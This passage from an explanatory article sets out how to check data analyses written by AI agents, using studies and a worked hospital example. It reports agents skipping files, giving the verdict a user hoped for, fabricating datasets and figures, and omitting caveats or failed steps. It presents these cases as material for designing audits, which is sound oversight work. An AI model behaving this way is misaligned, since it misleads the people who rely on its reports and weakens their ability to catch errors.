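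Forecasts of ability also leave out failures that have little to do with ability, such as when an agent skips files it could have read or gives the verdict the user hoped for. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same kind of ratings to predict errors before a model answers, but also proposes measuring a model's propensities (what it tends to do) along with its abilities.

Many silent errors are also hard to predict with ADeLe because it rates the question, while these errors depend on the data. The hospital manager's request would probably get moderate ratings, since it involves a standard comparison with two adjustments. Nothing in the request shows that some of the blank readmission dates belong to patients nobody followed up.

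## Which checks catch which failures

Because nobody can reliably foresee whether an agent's analysis will fail, someone has to check it afterwards. Each check catches some kinds of failure and misses others:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Results the code never produced | Mistakes in the code, such as a wrong join |
| Trace every reported number to an output | Invented figures, false reports, numbers attached to the wrong thing | Wrong results reported faithfully, and results left out |
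| Count rows and files | Repeated or lost rows, skipped files | Wrong values in the right number of rows |
| Repeat the analysis in fresh runs | Results that depend on an arbitrary choice | Errors that every run makes |
| Use neutral wording | Sycophancy | Errors unrelated to the user's wishes |
| Fix the specification in advance | P-hacking, convenient standards of evidence | A bad plan, or code that departs from the plan |
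| Plant a known effect, or remove the effect | Expectations that override data, understated uncertainty | Faults that affect the altered and the real data alike |
| Ask a second model | Many misreported claims | Errors both models make, and many omissions |

### Rerunning the code and tracing the numbers

Rerunning the saved code in a clean session shows whether it produces the reported results. This exposes a regression that never finished, or a table that depended on a variable left over from an earlier step. But code with a wrong join gives the same wrong total every time, so rerunning it makes the total look correct. Rerunning also reproduces any figure the model typed into the code, like the wrong "peak worker surplus" in the dashboard about workers and retirees.

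A reviewer can catch such figures by tracing each number in the report to the calculation behind it. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (*DiscoveryAgent*, 2026) tested how well a model can do this. They took 50 claims from a report by their own research agent and falsified 25 of them, for example by inflating an effect or removing a caveat. GPT-5.6 Sol had to find the false ones. Its F1 score, which is 1 if it flags every false claim and no true ones, was 0.965 when it had the agent's trace and 0.268 when it had only the report.

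*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports a smaller gap with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged whether research projects contained a particular flaw. It was right 51.4% of the time with only each project's paper, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code. Even then, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

Queen and colleagues falsified the claims after the research was finished, so the trace still contained the correct version. If the agent had joined two tables wrongly, the report would have matched the trace and the check would have missed the error. The check is also harder when the trace is disorganised. In the logs of another coding agent, all three audits missed the removal of a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated a model on the same data. The evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

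Software can do some of the matching, but formatting can cause errors. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a program that read "200-142-16" as 200, −142 and −16, and so missed that an agent had reused a faulty value of 142.

### Auditing the computation instead of the answer

A wrong calculation can give the right answer by luck. Suppose a query for the region with the highest revenue should exclude trial accounts but doesn't, and the same region comes first either way. The answer is correct today but could be wrong after the next data update. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) therefore proposes auditing the calculation as well as the answer.

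Their audit has seven criteria. The trace should state the calculation explicitly, be executable, use columns that exist, perform the operations the user asked for, give the same result when rerun, support the final answer and be open to inspection. In their experiment, a program tested the criteria it could check directly, mainly by comparing each query's joins, filters and groupings with those of a reference query.

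Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 100 database questions in three ways. It wrote the query directly, summarised the operations in prose first, or first filled in an "execution contract", a structured list of the tables, filters and calculations it intended to use. The last column follows from the other three:

| Written before the query | Correct answers | Traces that passed | Correct answers with a failed trace | Wrong answers with a passing trace |
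|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 39 | 11 | 30 |
| Summary in prose | 22 | 43 | 13 | 34 |
| Execution contract | 24 | 40 | 11 | 27 |

Between 46% and 59% of the correct answers had a trace that failed. These rates are very uncertain because there were so few correct answers (the 95% interval for the contract is 26% to 67%), so they don't show which method is best. The program also rejects some valid queries because it cannot establish they are equivalent to the reference. Dutta and Moharir did not measure how often this happens, so the audit's true detection rate is unknown.

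Wrong answers with a passing trace are a bigger problem for a reviewer. Across the three methods, 25% of answers with a passing trace were correct, compared with 20% of answers with a failed trace. Passing the audit was therefore almost no evidence that an answer was right. Some of the "wrong" answers may have been defensible readings of ambiguous questions. But a real analysis has no reference query, so the program would have to compare the code with a contract that the same model wrote.

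### Counting rows and files

Counting rows before and after each step would show that the clinic's join turned 100 patients into 130 rows. A list of opened files would show that the agent opened only 11 of 80. Ordinary software can produce both, so these checks take little effort and do not depend on a model's judgement.

However, checking a count only works if the reviewer knows what it should be. In the study of eye patients, the wrong number of eyes looked normal to anyone who did not know the correct number. Checking counts also does not catch wrong values or files that the agent opened but barely read.

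### Fresh runs and neutral wording

If 30% of runs reach one verdict and 70% reach the other, five fresh runs have an 83% chance of including both (1 − 0.7⁵ − 0.3⁵). Comparing runs cannot expose a mistake that occurs in every run.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, use many runs to judge whether a reported result is typical. Their m-value is the probability that another defensible analysis of the same data gives a result at least as extreme. For the question about immigration and support for the welfare state, they collected 4,392 specifications that another model had reviewed and approved. The middle 95% of the test statistics ranged from −5.3 to 2.9, so the data could support significant results in either direction. One human analysis with a statistic of −12.2 had an m-value of 0.03.

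The m-value depends on which analyses the agents try. When Miao and colleagues repeated the exercise with a different model and harness, the m-values for 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of 0.05. This suggests that the choice of agent doesn't matter much, but both models could still overlook the same kind of analysis.

Fresh runs can also test for sycophancy if the prompt leaves out what the user hopes to find in half of them. Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. On the immigration question, the gap between the two sides' estimates was 72% of the gap between the estimates of human researchers with opposing views.

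The two sides obtained nearly the same results in the first round. The gap grew as they searched, and grew again when they chose what to report. This may help explain why Alizadeh and colleagues, who did not require such a long search followed by a single choice, found that a stated belief hardly affected estimates. Neutral wording is therefore probably most useful when an agent will try many specifications.

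This check can fail because the wanted result may also appear in a column name or a file of notes. Removing too much context can harm the analysis too, for example if the manager's message explained which readmissions were planned.

### Fixing the specification in advance

Researchers preregister a study by writing down the sample, the variables and the analysis before they see the data. With an agent, a user can run the analysis many times and then "preregister" the version that gave the result they wanted. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) notes that users can always do these trial runs on a released model, and proposes committing to a plan for the next model to be released.

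A blind analysis is a more practical safeguard for a single file. The reviewer gives the agent a copy of the hospital data with the programme column shuffled, so the agent can't see the real effect whichever specification it tries. Once the agent has finished the code, the reviewer freezes it and runs it once on the real column. Dutta and Moharir recommend a stricter rule, that an agent should normally commit to its calculation before it sees any values, but they have not tested this.

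Shuffling can hide real problems too. If the nurse's phone calls led to more complete records for patients in the programme, the two groups would look equally complete in the shuffled copy, and the agent would have no reason to deal with the difference.

Specifying only part of the analysis in advance may not help. Agents with opposing beliefs still disagreed when Miao and colleagues told them all to estimate the same quantity. The plan also needs to specify the exclusions, control variables and what will count as support for the hypothesis. Someone must then check the code against the plan, since the agent in the study of eye patients did not always follow it.

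### Planting a known effect

A reviewer who alters the data knows what an honest analysis should find. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so no honest method should score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. A system called The AI Scientist v2 scored above these limits in 5 of 20 runs, including 3 at 100%. In these runs, the system had often used only part of the data or created new data, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

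Comparing scores with the ceiling did not catch every failure. In a run of another system, Agent Laboratory, the agent made up a dataset and scored 66%, below the ceiling of 70%. The researchers discovered the fabrication from the run's code and logs. Both systems used models from 2025 or earlier.

Removing an effect can be just as useful. Suppose a join has made four copies of every hospital admission, which halves the calculated standard error. If the reviewer shuffles the programme column of the original file 100 times and runs the agent's saved code on each shuffled file, about 33 of the results will be significant at the 5% level, instead of the expected 5. The agent doesn't need to repeat any work.

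But if the code misreads blank readmission dates, it will misread them in the altered files too, so it could recover a planted drop of 10 points almost perfectly and still give the wrong result for the real patients.

### Asking a second model

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper. A second model checking a data analysis could similarly miss that the report leaves out a failed regression.

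Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that flagged every sentence would have scored well. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tests another AI checker for both missed mistakes and false alarms. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and people confirmed 83% of the 316 problems it flagged in a separate set of papers.

A weak checker can also give false reassurance. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers swapped two columns and several rows in a table of facts taken from published documents. The model confirmed the misplaced entries as correct and cited page numbers for them.

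Models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, so two models that analyse the hospital file separately may both misread the blank dates. A second model is probably more useful for comparing the report with the trace, a narrower task at which GPT-5.6 Sol did well.

### Posit's comparison of harnesses

A better harness might prevent some errors before anyone has to check for them. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026) compares Posit Assistant's harness with a minimal one on the plots with misleading names in bluffbench, the test in which models describe plots that contradict expectations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher in Posit's harness, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did about equally well in both.

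Posit was testing its own product on its own benchmark. Couch and Altman attribute the gain to the harness's instructions, but they did not test which instructions helped, and the code that assembles them is not public. They also report an advantage over "another popular coding agent" without naming it. The result suggests that instructions can help capable models with this kind of plot. Couch and Altman still say that no current combination of model and harness can be left to carry out a new analysis largely on its own, so they design their agents to be easy to audit.

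### The human reviewer

Few experiments have measured how often people catch errors in analyses written by AI. In one of the most direct, Queen and colleagues planted errors in a paper that their agent had generated and gave eight people an hour to find them. Four people had the paper and the code, and only one of them found a planted error, for an average of 0.25 errors per person. The other four could also question an auditing agent, and they found an average of 3.5 errors each.

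Eight people are too few for a precise estimate, and the developers were testing their own system. The second group's tool could also search the research logs, which the first group did not have, so the logs may explain part of the difference. The people with only the code reported 21 problems, but only one matched a planted error.

Experts may also find nothing wrong because each analysis is defensible on its own. Miao and colleagues showed reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields summaries of 40 analyses by their agents, without revealing that AI had written them. The reviewers could not see the other 99 models that each agent had fitted. For 31 of the 40 analyses, most of the assigned reviewers found no major error, although agents with opposing beliefs had reached conflicting conclusions. The reviewers often disagreed (0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement),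 so whether an analysis passed also depended on who reviewed it.

Knowing how to write the code does not guarantee a useful check either. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), people who already knew the query language SQL worked faster with a language model but wrote less accurate queries, and their checking did not improve the results. The sample was small, and a technical failure in one session accounts for part of the lower accuracy. In the larger experiment with 288 researchers, AI-assisted teams also did worse, finding fewer than half as many major errors as teams without AI.

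Fluent text makes it easy to rely on a model too much. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 77 people did everyday tasks, such as summarising an article, with a model that supplied plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs, and some accepted false statements despite hesitating. An explanation from the model may make this worse. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) cites a study in which people were more likely to accept false claims when a model had written evidence supporting those claims.

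Listing the assumptions behind an AI's work may help people find errors more than explaining the work does. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people were best at judging whether an AI's plans and drafts contained errors when the interface drew attention to the assumptions. These experiments involved general writing and factual claims, so they are only indirect evidence about statistical reports.

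Agents are also hard to follow as they work. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) observed ten biologists using Claude Science on their own data, and eight had trouble following what the agent was doing. Four of them repeatedly switched to a separate image viewer because they could not check its work against the tissue using its static plots.

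In a May 2025 US survey, about 75% of those who answered the question said they checked AI output at least some of the time, for example against other online sources (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). The survey did not measure whether they found any errors, and a hospital's private file has no online source to check against.

### The cost of checking

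Computing time now costs much less than a competent reviewer's time. One of Miao and colleagues' agents completed an analysis with 100 models in about 15 minutes for $1.68, so ten fresh runs would cost about $17. Hugie and colleagues cite a study in which 21 programmers spent 22.4% of their time thinking about and verifying an assistant's suggestions. In Hugie and colleagues' own study, one participant needed 24 minutes after a failed first attempt just to get a working view of the data.

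When users postpone this work, they build up what Cheng (2025), in *Keeping LLMs in Their Lane*, calls "review debt". The analysis advances quickly while unchecked code accumulates, and someone has to review it before anyone relies on the findings. If nobody does, the time saved comes from skipping the review.

A check is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the probability of the failure, d is the share of such failures the check catches, L is the cost of missing one and c is the cost of the check. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a join has repeated rows, a row count catches 90% of such errors, and missing one would waste 40 hours of staff time. The count saves 0.05 × 0.9 × 40 = 1.8 hours on average and takes a few minutes. A three-hour expert review that catches half of the errors with a combined probability of 10% saves only 2 hours. It would not be worthwhile for an internal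 memo with these stakes, but it would be for a decision that affects patients' care.

### Reviewing the hospital analysis

Suppose the manager mentions that the board hopes to extend the programme. The agent reports that the programme "significantly reduced readmissions by 2.1 percentage points (p = 0.046), with the same pattern in all eight wards." A reviewer could start with the cheapest checks:

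1. **Count the rows and wards.** The regression used 4,800 rows, but the file has 1,200 admissions. A join with a staffing table repeated each admission four times. The code also analysed only three wards.
2. **Trace the numbers.** The 2.1 and the 0.046 both appear in the output. Nothing in the trace supports the statement about the other five wards, so the reviewer deletes it and has the agent analyse them.
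3. **Correct the join and rerun the code.** The drop is still 2.1 points, but the standard error rises from 1.05 to 2.1 and the p-value to 0.32. Rerunning the original code would only have reproduced the 0.046.
4. **Ask what the blanks mean.** The records office explains that nobody followed up with 60 of the patients, 30 in each group. Leaving them out changes the unadjusted drop only from 3.0 to 3.2 points. If all 60 had been in the group with the usual discharge, the drop would have been 5 points, with a p-value of about 0.03. No automatic check on the file could have settled this.
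5. **Fix the specification and test the wording.** The reviewer writes down the exclusions, the adjustments and what would count as evidence that the programme works. Five fresh runs with a neutral request all conclude that the data don't show an effect. Of five runs that mention the board, two call the programme effective, with almost the same estimates. The reviewer keeps the estimates and rejects those two verdicts.
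6. **Shuffle the programme column, then plant an effect.** The corrected code gives a significant result in 6 of 100 shuffled copies, close to the expected 5. When the reviewer plants a drop of 10 points, the code recovers it to within the expected error.

The reviewer can now trust the calculation much more, and the conclusion has changed from "significantly reduced readmissions" to "this file does not show whether the programme lowered readmissions". None of these checks can make up for the lack of random assignment.
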